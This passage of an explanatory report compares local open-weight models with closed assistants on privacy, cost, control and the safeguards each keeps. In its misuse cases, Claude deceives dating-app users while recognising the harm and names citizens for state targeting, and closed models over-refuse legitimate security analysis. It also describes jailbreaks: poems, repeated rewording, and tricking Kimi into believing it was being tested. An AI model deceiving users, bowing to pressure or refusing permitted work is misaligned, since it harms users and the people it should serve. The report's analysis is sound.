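The publishers now allege that OpenAI held a much larger collection all along. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions against the company for withholding evidence (Ray, 2026, *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*). They say an OpenAI engineer testified that, before the Times sued, the company had gathered about 78 million de-identified conversations to check for copyright problems itself (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report). In August OpenAI denied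 breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search the material (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI was copying and analysing users' chats for its own legal purposes before any court was involved.

Police requests for chats are rare, whereas a single civil lawsuit reached 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2026) says it will release user data to government agencies only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for content such as prompts and files, and released data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. It also released account details, such as names and payment information, for 307 accounts. More than a billion people use its models each week, by the company's count, so the chance that the police will ask for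 any one person's chats is tiny.

Those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and the court could reach their chats only because OpenAI had them. A court can also order someone to hand over chats saved on a laptop, but it would have to direct the order at that person. This is probably the clearest privacy gain from running a model locally.

### What a local model leaves exposed

A weights file can't send data by itself, so any text that leaves the computer leaves through the chat program or something connected to it. Turning off the internet connection is an easy partial check. A local model will keep answering, and nothing can leak over the network while the connection is off.

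The computer is the most obvious weakness. Anyone who can unlock it, or who has installed spyware on it, can read the user's prompts. Chat programs also commonly save conversations on the disk, often unencrypted, and if the user backs up that folder to an online service, another company gets a copy. Some programs may send their makers usage statistics or crash reports, which may include parts of the conversation, depending on the program and its settings. A wrong network setting can also leave the model open to strangers on the internet.

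When a user asks a local model about a rare disease and lets it search the web, a search company receives the query the model writes. Closed assistants also send out search queries, and King and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT can use what it remembers about a user to inform searches through other companies. Programs that let a model open files and run commands add another risk. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, the security writer Micah Lee (2026) recommends open-weight models for privacy but warns that such a program could share a user's data or make the computer less secure. He suggests running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with only the files the program needs.

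Model files from unknown uploaders carry two risks. Some older file formats can contain program code that runs when the user opens the file, so it is safer to use a format designed to hold only data, such as safetensors or GGUF. Someone may also have trained the model to misbehave, for example by putting private text into a web address it opens in a browser, and no file format protects against this. Without tools, such a model could only print the text back to its user.

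Training data raises a different problem, because the people whose privacy is at stake are those whose details were in the data. Brottare and Alander (2025), in *Assessing Privacy vs. Efficiency Tradeoffs in Open-Source Large Language Models*, a master's thesis, tried several attacks on open models. In one, they gave a model text associated with an email address and counted how often it produced the address. In another, they tried to tell whether a text had been in the training data by measuring the model's perplexity, or how surprised it is by the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

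perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln(qᵢ))

where n is the number of tokens and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gave every token 0.1, it is 10. An unusually low value suggests that the model has seen the text before.

Brottare and Alander found no consistent link between how open a model was and how well it resisted these attacks, so choosing a more open model does not guarantee protection against such leaks. This matters most to an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the weights may then contain some of those records. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can try to extract the records, with no provider to notice or limit the attempts.

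### Three arrangements between the chatbot and the laptop

Confidentiality rules out consumer chatbots for some work. *Forget ChatGPT*, a Nature article by Hutson, quotes a researcher who warned that sending identifiable data to a commercial service could break data-protection rules. The news organisation ProPublica tells its journalists not to use hosted services for anything that isn't public, because the services might leak information about sources, according to a staff member who shared the article. Lawyers who use such services risk losing the legal protection for their communications with clients, according to *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025). These users don't necessarily need a model that runs on a laptop, since there are at least three other arrangements.

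With a zero-retention contract, a customer can keep using a closed assistant while limiting what its provider stores. OpenAI says that it never logs prompts or answers under such an agreement. These agreements were exempt from the preservation order, which is some evidence that they work as promised. The provider's computers still have to process the text in readable form, so the customer relies on the company to follow the contract and keep the text secure during processing. Customers should also check which services the contract covers. OpenAI's ordinary developer interface keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and the preservation order did apply to it.

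Sealed hardware lets a company run an open-weight model without being able to read the prompts, at least in principle. The technical name is a trusted execution environment, and it generally works like this:

1. The chip encrypts the program's memory while it runs, so that the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
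3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code the host claims to run.
4. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt so that only the program inside the sealed environment can read it.

Micah Lee uses a host called Maple, which runs open-weight models this way, and says it can't spy on conversations, though his article doesn't test its security. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code inside the environment, which could save the prompts. The app has to make the checks, and if the host also wrote the app, most users couldn't tell whether it did. Researchers have broken earlier designs of this kind, sometimes with physical access to the machine. Such hosts are attractive because they can run much larger models than a laptop could hold. Maple's list includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3.

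An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own server. The text then stays inside the organisation, but administrators can read the logs. The organisation, rather than an outside provider, decides how long to keep them, and a court can order it to hand them over. For an employee, this may be no more private than a company ChatGPT account, where administrators can also see users' content, according to OpenAI policy text quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies.

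| Arrangement | Who can see a prompt | What stays stored | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot, default settings | The provider, some reviewers, and courts or police through the provider | Chats, for months or indefinitely | The provider and its contractors |
| Zero-retention contract | The provider's systems, while they compute the answer | Nothing at the provider, if it keeps its word | The provider |
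| Open model in sealed hardware | Nobody at the host, if the seal holds | Whatever the app or the code inside saves | The chip maker, the code's authors and the app |
| Organisation's own server | The organisation's administrators | Logs, for as long as it chooses | Its own technical staff |
| One computer, offline | Anyone with access to the computer | Chat history on the disk | The chat program and everyone who uses the machine |

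### A clinic's patient notes

Suppose a small clinic sees 40 patients a day and wants a short summary of each patient's notes before the appointment. The notes contain diagnoses and medication, so a consumer chatbot on default settings is a poor choice.

A laptop can do the job. At the speed Meta measured for Muse Glimmer on a MacBook, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token summary take about 97 seconds per patient, or 65 minutes for all 40, plus the time the model needs to read the notes. No outside company receives any of the data. But the chat program's history may become a second set of patient records outside the clinic's normal system. The clinic would have to encrypt the disk, clear the history, turn off web search and keep the laptop somewhere safe.

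If the clinic ran the model on its own server, all its staff could use it, and the clinic could keep the chat logs under the same rules as its other records. But many small clinics pay an outside firm to look after their computers, and that firm's technicians could read the logs. The clinic may just be replacing an AI company with a local contractor, though it probably already trusts that contractor with its patient records.

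A zero-retention contract would give the clinic the strongest model and the least maintenance. In the United States, the provider would normally also have to sign a business associate agreement, which health privacy law requires when an outside company handles identifiable records. The contract wouldn't cover notes a doctor pasted into a personal ChatGPT account. With a sealed host, the clinic would rely on encryption as well as a promise, but its auditors would have to accept the encryption as evidence, and a small clinic is unlikely to have anyone who can check it.

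The choice also depends on whether a small model's summaries are good enough. The evidence Sokhansanj cites is encouraging but only partly relevant. Researchers have used local models to remove identifying details from radiology reports and to run an offline chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure. Neither task is the same as summarising a patient's history, and he gives no accuracy figures for either. He counts summarising a document among the tasks local models do well enough for practical purposes, but says they trail on very long inputs, such as several documents at once, and a patient's file often contains several documents. But the facts are in the notes, so a small model's narrower knowledge should matter less here than in a science exam.

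Checking the summaries also takes time. *Privacy vs Power*, from the software company Galois, describes an intern's trial of local models on a project for a government contractor whose data couldn't go to an ordinary cloud service. It reports that supervising the models took at least as long as writing the code by hand would have. Even models with 70 billion parameters failed to read the text in diagrams, which would matter to a clinic with scanned letters. Those were 2025 models writing code, and newer ones are better. Even so, before relying on the summaries, a clinic would need to compare a sample with the full notes, looking especially for missing drugs and wrong doses.

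The clinic could also use a local model to remove names and other identifying details, then send the rest to a stronger closed model. The remaining text may still identify a patient. King and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot not just that they have HIV but how they got it, and they note that language models can infer personal information from context. In a small town, an unusual diagnosis, an age and an occupation may be enough. Removing more detail protects the patient better but makes the summary less useful. The publishers suing OpenAI make a similar complaint about their sample of 20 million chats, saying that so much had been removed that the court called it unusable.

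## What local models do for access, cost and control

A model on the user's own machine requires no account or monthly fee, and no company can withdraw it. Advocates often use "access" to cover four separate benefits: a lower price, availability where closed assistants don't work, permanence, and the freedom to adapt the model. For ordinary users, price is the least persuasive of the four.

### Price

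Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. Someone who has to buy one should compare its price with the subscription it replaces:

months to repay = price of the machine ÷ (monthly subscription − monthly electricity)

saranfn's newsletter article *Are Small Language Models the New AI Default?* (2026) lists two desktops built for running models locally, the Framework Desktop at $1,999 and Nvidia's DGX Spark at $3,999. Subscriptions to closed assistants commonly cost about $20 a month for ordinary use and $200 for the heaviest. Running a 120-watt machine for five hours a day costs about $3 a month at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, replacing a $20 subscription with a $2,000 machine would save $17 a month, so the machine would take 2,000 ÷ 17 = 118 months, or almost ten years, to pay for itself. It would take about ten months if it replaced a $200 subscription.

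| What the buyer does | Monthly saving | $2,000 machine repaid in | $4,000 machine repaid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a $20 subscription | $17 | 118 months | 235 months |
| Cancels a $200 subscription | $197 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Moves from $200 to $20 and runs the rest locally | $177 | 11 months | 23 months |
| Keeps a $20 subscription as well | −$3 | never | never |

Few people keep a computer for ten years. Over five years, the $2,000 machine costs about $36 a month including electricity, more than a $20 subscription. The ten-month figure holds only if the local model can do everything the $200 subscription did. People who pay that much usually want the strongest model for long, difficult jobs, where small models trail most. Even saranfn, who advises starting with a small model, keeps a closed assistant open in another tab for hard tasks. The last two rows apply to readers who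 do the same and pay for that assistant.

The cost comparison looks better for local models when people don't need a new computer. By saranfn's estimate, a laptop with 16 GB of memory runs a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters comfortably, and a model of that size is roughly as good at general chat as GPT-3.5 was in 2023. But closed assistants also have free versions, which often use a much better model. People whose questions fit within the free limits save no money by switching, although they gain privacy and can ask as many questions as they like.

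Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is often cheaper than running it at home. Any company with servers can offer such a model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Hosts also spread that cost by processing many customers' requests at once, whereas a home computer sits idle most of the day.

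Hosts have generally charged well under a dollar per million tokens for open models of around 30 billion parameters. If the $2,000 machine produced 23.7 tokens a second, the speed Meta measured for Muse Glimmer on a more expensive MacBook, using it five hours a day would generate about 12.8 million tokens a month at $2.84 per million. Someone who generated only 50,000 tokens a day would pay about $24 per million.

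As a rule of thumb, saranfn recommends a paid interface for anyone making fewer than about 1,000 varied requests a day, and a local model once the workload passes a few million tokens a day. The MacBook would need 24 hours to write 2 million tokens. A few million tokens a day is the workload of a business, even though most of it can be text that the model reads, which is faster than writing.

Long conversations are an exception, because a paid interface normally charges again for the whole history at every turn. The newsletter cites one conversation with Claude, tracked by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, in which a 14-token question cost $0.0018 at the first turn and $2.41 by turn 260. Providers discount repeated text, sometimes heavily. A local user pays nothing extra per token but is limited by memory and waiting time.

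The price of the machine matters most in poor countries. For a worker who earns $200 a month, the desktop costs ten months' pay, while the $20 subscription costs a tenth of their pay each month. Many people in these countries have a phone and no computer. The smallest Gemma 4 fits in 1.1 GB, and saranfn reports that a 2026 flagship phone can generate more than 100 tokens a second. But a flagship phone can cost as much as a laptop, and cheap phones have little memory to spare. For most people who have only a phone, the free version of a closed assistant is probably the better deal if they have a working connection.

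### Availability

A local model keeps working on a ship, in a village without a signal, or while a provider's servers are down. It doesn't save much mobile data, because a 300-token reply is little more than a kilobyte of text. Even with generous overhead, the 1.1 GB download uses as much data as many thousands of replies. The benefit is for people who sometimes have no connection and can download the file once or copy it from a friend's memory card.

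Some people with a good internet connection still can't get a closed assistant. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its assistant in China, for example. People in unserved countries can download a model's weights from a mirror site and use them without an account or a foreign bank card.

A provider can also restrict who can use a model or what it will do for them. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations for defensive work, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026, its team completed the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

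Nobody can restrict open-weight models to approved users. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two US House committees examined Chinese procurement records and found a military project intended to use models from four Chinese developers on an isolated network. The committees noted that major American companies were using some of the same model families.

### Permanence

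When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after they complained. Users of a downloaded model don't face this risk, because the developer can't change their copy, raise its price or switch it off. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers most of the small models listed earlier, is irrevocable by its own terms, so a developer that changes its mind can only put a different licence on its next model.

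That next model may not come with weights. The Business Times reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without them in November 2026. A draft Chinese rule from October would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure and could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". These measures target large or dangerous models, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen is neither. But people who build on a family of free models depend on its maker to keep releasing them, and can only be sure of keeping the versions they have already downloaded.

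In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that Chinese open-weight models could create a costly dependence, as Huawei's network equipment did. That equipment spread because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. An estimate from DoorDash, the food delivery company, partly supports this warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

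The Huawei comparison is weaker on the risk of being cut off, because a company that holds a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer does. But its own government may press it to stop. An American order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

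A model that never changes does not improve, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Web search only partly makes up for that. Renting an open model from a host gives the customer less control than running it locally but more than using a closed service. The host can drop the model, as a closed provider can, but the customer can look for another host or download the weights.

### Freedom to adapt

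Whoever holds a model's weights can fine-tune it for a trade, a language or a research project. Training all the weights takes much more memory than running the model. For each weight, the usual method stores the weight, its gradient (which guides the next adjustment) and two running averages based on past gradients. At 16 bits each, these four values take 8 bytes per weight, or 64 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model.

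A method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes this possible on a home computer. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. If B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, the trainer adjusts only 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many. If the same proportion held for the whole model, the trainable part would need about half a gigabyte. The frozen part takes 4 GB at 4 bits, so the job could fit on an ordinary gaming card, with some room for the text it is processing. However, a correction built from such thin matrices can't represent every possible change to W.

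Fine-tuning works best for narrow jobs. A plumbing firm could train a model to write quotes in its own format from a few hundred old ones. Adapting a model to a language that barely appeared in its original training data is much harder, because fine-tuning adds little broad knowledge, as the 2023 imitation models showed. The newsletter lists languages other than English and Chinese among small models' weak spots, so the speakers who most need an adapted model may also have the hardest time making one. Saving money can also be a poor reason to fine-tune a small model, and saranfn advises against doing it to save $40 a month.

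Many people adapt models. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as derive from Meta's models. Hugging Face's listings of derived models include compressed copies and mixtures of existing models as well as fine-tuned ones, so the number adapted to a new task is smaller.

Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but the customer can't take the tuned model elsewhere. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility", according to Uren (2026) in Lawfare.

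Having the weights also lets researchers repeat an experiment. The software usually picks each token at random, using a number generator that starts from a chosen value called the seed. With the same weights, software, settings and seed, the same machine will normally produce the same text again. A different graphics card may round numbers slightly differently, which can change a token and all the text after it, so careful researchers also record the hardware.

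The provider of a closed assistant may change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name, or shut it down. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's training examples, in January 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the step that generated those examples, though anyone with the LLaMA 7B weights can still rerun the fine-tuning.

### Who uses open-weight models, and where they run them

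The House committees spent seven months asking American companies why they use Chinese models. They found that "Cost, customization, and near-frontier performance are driving adoption", and that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Uren reports the committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through a paid interface. That is the most extreme comparison, and it applies only to rented models, because the committees did not evaluate what it costs a company to run a model itself.

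Most of the company evidence comes from three firms, whose cases the committees call "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on a service provider's machines in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash reported deploying 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs, a small sum for a company of its size. Neither firm had paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS.

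Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, too many to run on a laptop. Companies that build on open weights this way do gain control over the model and its price, but their experience is evidence about open-weight models on servers rather than small models at home.

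It is also unclear how common such companies are. The committees call Chinese open-weight models "already widely used across the American economy". *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models of any origin were "far from the norm" in business AI, except in some niches and in highly regulated industries. An engineer at the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that clients talk about them a lot but that he didn't yet see them used at scale. Both accounts may be right, because many companies can use a model for only a small part of their work.

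Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, suggest a much larger role. According to Uren, 60% of the tokens in its American requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they leave out models that companies run on their own servers. That is true of total use, but the 60% share could be too high for the country as a whole, because the data also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Developers who use a service for switching between models are also probably more likely than most to shop around on price.

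OpenRouter's usage figures cover only models run on rented servers, and this limit matters most for the smallest models. A report OpenRouter wrote with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that models under 15 billion parameters were losing share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions that finding because developers design models of this size to run efficiently. When someone moves such a model from a rented server to a laptop, OpenRouter no longer counts their use, so local use could grow while the measured share falls.

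Downloads from Hugging Face include models that people run at home, and most downloads are of small models. Hugging Face found that models with under a billion parameters made up 92.48% of downloads from the 50 most downloaded organisations and users on its site. theCUBE Research puts their share at 83% of all downloads to date of models that declare their size, and the share of models above 100 billion parameters at about 1%.

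Neither count separates chat models from other kinds, and many models under a billion parameters can't hold a conversation, so these numbers don't establish saranfn's conclusion that small language models account for most use of open-weight models. One of the site's most popular files, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has about 23 million parameters and turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines. Other small models recognise speech or label images.

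According to Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026), Hugging Face's figures show that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters to 20.8 billion, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few huge models can raise the mean this much. If 2% of downloads were of trillion-parameter models, they alone would bring it to 20 billion.

Better evidence for small chat models comes from Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who report that Qwen2.5 models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters were downloaded more than 750 million times in 2025. All of these would run on an ordinary laptop. But the total measures downloads, not users, and companies download the same files for their servers. An automated test that downloads a model every hour adds 8,760 to the total in a year, while a person who downloads it once and talks to it every day adds one.

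## The safeguards of a closed assistant and where each one sits

ChatGPT and Claude are services in which the model is only one component, and most of their safeguards against misuse are in the other components. Someone who downloads Gemma or Qwen gets a file of weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains how the company prepared its strongest model for release, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check traffic, and later analysis to find and disrupt abuse. Of these, only the refusals are in the weights. Closed assistants also have several other protections, and a model run locally lacks nearly all of them.

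### Refusal training

A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. The developer collects requests the model shouldn't answer, such as asking how to make explosives, and trains the model until a refusal is the most probable reply. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

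Training only makes a model more likely to refuse, so a reworded request can still get through. People have gotten past refusals by writing harmful requests as poems, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Wording that defeats a refusal is called a jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests in OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

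An attacker can also keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests however the user words them. But the calculation shows why a provider would want to detect when someone sends the same request ten times.

### What the provider's servers add

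The provider puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message and trains the model to give them priority. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. OpenAI writes the system message in ChatGPT, but a user running gpt-oss on a laptop can write it, so the same training makes the model defer to whoever runs it. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a test environment.

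A filter, or classifier, is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores a prompt or an answer for a particular kind of harm and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to its Claude Fable models and sends most blocked requests to a weaker model. OpenAI scans prompts, answers and uploaded files, and typically warns the user or blocks the reply when a scan flags something. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These classifiers are presumably harder to evade by rewording.

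Account monitoring covers what a person does over time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag suspicious accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read the surrounding material to judge what the user intended. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI can close all of the person's accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible threat to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

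Identity checks and restricted tiers let a provider give some users access to more of a model's abilities than others. Anthropic can ask the owner of an account with suspicious activity to prove their identity, and offers its Mythos models only to approved partners. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky, and planned to open the model's full abilities first to a small group of testers.

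Protections for minors and people in crisis are partly trained into the model and partly run by the service. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm a distressed user and point them towards real help, and the app shows local crisis services. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings. They can't read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress. A local model may still suggest a helpline, but it can't alert anyone.

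The provider can also update a safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. By contrast, OpenAI cannot add protections to the released gpt-oss weights or revoke access to them, even if attackers retrain them.

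The provider's contract with users also sets usage rules, which don't stop anyone from typing a request but give the provider grounds to close an account.

### What survives outside the service

In the table, "publishing the weights" means the maker releases the model unchanged. "Deliberate modification" means someone alters the published weights to remove safeguards, so the service-side protections are already gone by then.

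| Safeguard | Where it sits | Survives publishing the weights | Survives distillation by an outsider | Survives deliberate modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Yes | Not reliably | Usually not |
| Standing instructions | Service | No, though whoever runs the model can write new ones | No | No |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Service | No | No | No |
| Account monitoring and bans | Service | No | No | No |
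| Identity checks and restricted tiers | Service and contract | No | No | No |
| Protections for minors and people in crisis | Service, apart from trained replies in the weights | Trained replies only | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Updates | Service | No, because users must choose to download a new version | No | No |
| Withdrawal | Service | No | No | No |
| Usage rules | Contract | Only if the maker attaches them to the download | No | On paper only |

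The first column matters most to ordinary users because it covers people who don't want to remove any safeguards. An unmodified download keeps its trained refusals, including the trained replies to people in distress, and perhaps some written rules, but loses the other safeguards. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that with open-weight models "those safeguards are gone". That is true of the provider's filters and bans, but too strong for the refusals of an unmodified model.

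A maker can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially about biology, out of the text it used to train gpt-oss. This limits what the model knows but doesn't teach it to refuse requests. A later section covers how well the filtering holds up. OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections in its products. A company can do that, but a person chatting with gpt-oss-20b at home probably won't.

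Distillation copies even less, because the student learns only from the answers that its trainer collects. It never encounters the teacher's filters or account checks, and it sees refusals only if the trainer leaves them in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to illicitly distilled models. It also alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which goes further than the June letter to senators. The Qwen 3.5 family includes models for laptops, but Anthropic doesn't specify which sizes it means.

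### A network of dating apps

Anthropic's September misuse report also describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, while Claude played most of the people on them. In two weeks of April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio hired real people for video calls so that suspicious users could see a face. Users bought in-app coins to keep talking.

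Refusal training didn't help. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or the moneymaking. Both became clear from the operation as a whole, with its thousands of personas and an app control that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the product.

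Anthropic then banned the accounts, including throwaway ones and those belonging to the studio's employees. It told the other AI companies whose models the studio used for images and suggested replies, and gave Apple and Google the details they needed to find the apps. If the studio had run an open model on its own machines, no AI company would have had anything to notice. Apple and Google could still have removed the apps, but only after discovering the fraud themselves.

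The same report describes a similar case, in which someone in Mali, probably a consultant, used Claude to help build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the design work on Claude but didn't affect the system already in use, which ran on local models.

### Where closed safeguards fail and whom they block

Both cases also show that closed safeguards can fail for a long time before anyone acts. Elsewhere in the report, Claude refused to write a "stability maintenance" report for a user linked to Chinese security services, then, after further prompting, named ten private citizens to target for control. An Iranian user had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused but did better after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic banned a reseller platform that served virologists in countries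 Anthropic doesn't supply, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. The report includes only misuse that Anthropic found, so it can't show how much Anthropic's safeguards miss.

The safeguards also block harmless requests. At launch, those on Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. When Anthropic restored the model in July, it added a classifier that it says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The closed models that refused to help Hugging Face in July had mistaken its reverse engineering for an attempted exploit,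 CBS News reports. Providers' restrictions can also block legitimate uses in education and political organising, according to Sokhansanj.

Raising a filter's threshold would let through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones. Better classifiers reduce both kinds of error, but Anthropic thinks they can't solve the problem alone. It describes researchers who used Claude to design molecules, based on animal venoms, that could become either painkillers or poisons. The technical question is the same in both cases, so a filter can't determine the purpose from the question alone. Anthropic proposes offering such abilities only to trusted users, which means learning more about who they are.

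### Monitoring requires reading prompts

Monitoring also depends on keeping what users write. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each might look like a single odd request, and the attack is visible only when they are viewed together. Anthropic has therefore kept prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days since 9 June 2026. Business customers with zero-retention agreements had to give up that protection to use those models. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their chats.

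Anthropic says no employee can read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

These measures limit who reads the text, but they may not be enough for a clinic that has promised not to share its patients' records. A contract under which the provider keeps no text would protect the clinic, but it can also hide misuse, because the provider can then check requests only as they arrive. The reseller platform for virologists used a zero-retention service to conceal its content from Anthropic.

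Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise for large customers, in which the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, automated systems analyse it, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. This suits a bank worried about stolen logins. It looks weaker against a customer that is itself misusing the model, because that customer would be reviewing its own warnings. The rollout was due to begin in autumn 2026. Until then, eligible organisations may use the generally available Fable models without retention, though the filters still apply, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that non-enterprise subscribers stay under the June rule.

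A provider's monitoring can also reach people who never chose that provider. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while those customers believed that Kimi was answering. Anthropic could read the requests, and its report describes a user analysing camera footage of one targeted person and an engineer whose prompts exposed working passwords. If these customers had run Kimi on their own servers, Moonshot couldn't have forwarded the engineer's passwords, and Anthropic wouldn't have learned about the surveillance.

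## Whether safe behaviour passes from teacher to student

Anthropic's claim that Claude's safeguards don't survive distillation by outsiders is stronger than the independent evidence, which mostly shows that distilled models tend to refuse fewer harmful requests than similar models that nobody distilled. How much they lose depends on what the trainer did, and it helps to keep three situations apart:

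- The training data contain no refusals, so the student has none to copy.
- The student could already refuse harmful requests, and the training wears this away.
- The developer wants a student that refuses, and distils that behaviour on purpose.

Researchers usually measure the result as a harmful compliance rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. They send the model a fixed list of requests and have a second model judge the replies. Each list has its own requests and judge, so rates are best compared between models tested on the same list.

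### Training data without refusals

Someone who wants to copy an assistant's programming skill doesn't need its refusals and will probably remove any from the training data. If the student started as a raw pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, it will then have had no refusal training.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found that a copy of a medical model gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 test prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for the untuned model the copy was built from. However, the teacher had little safe behaviour to pass on, since it answered most of the prompts unsafely itself.

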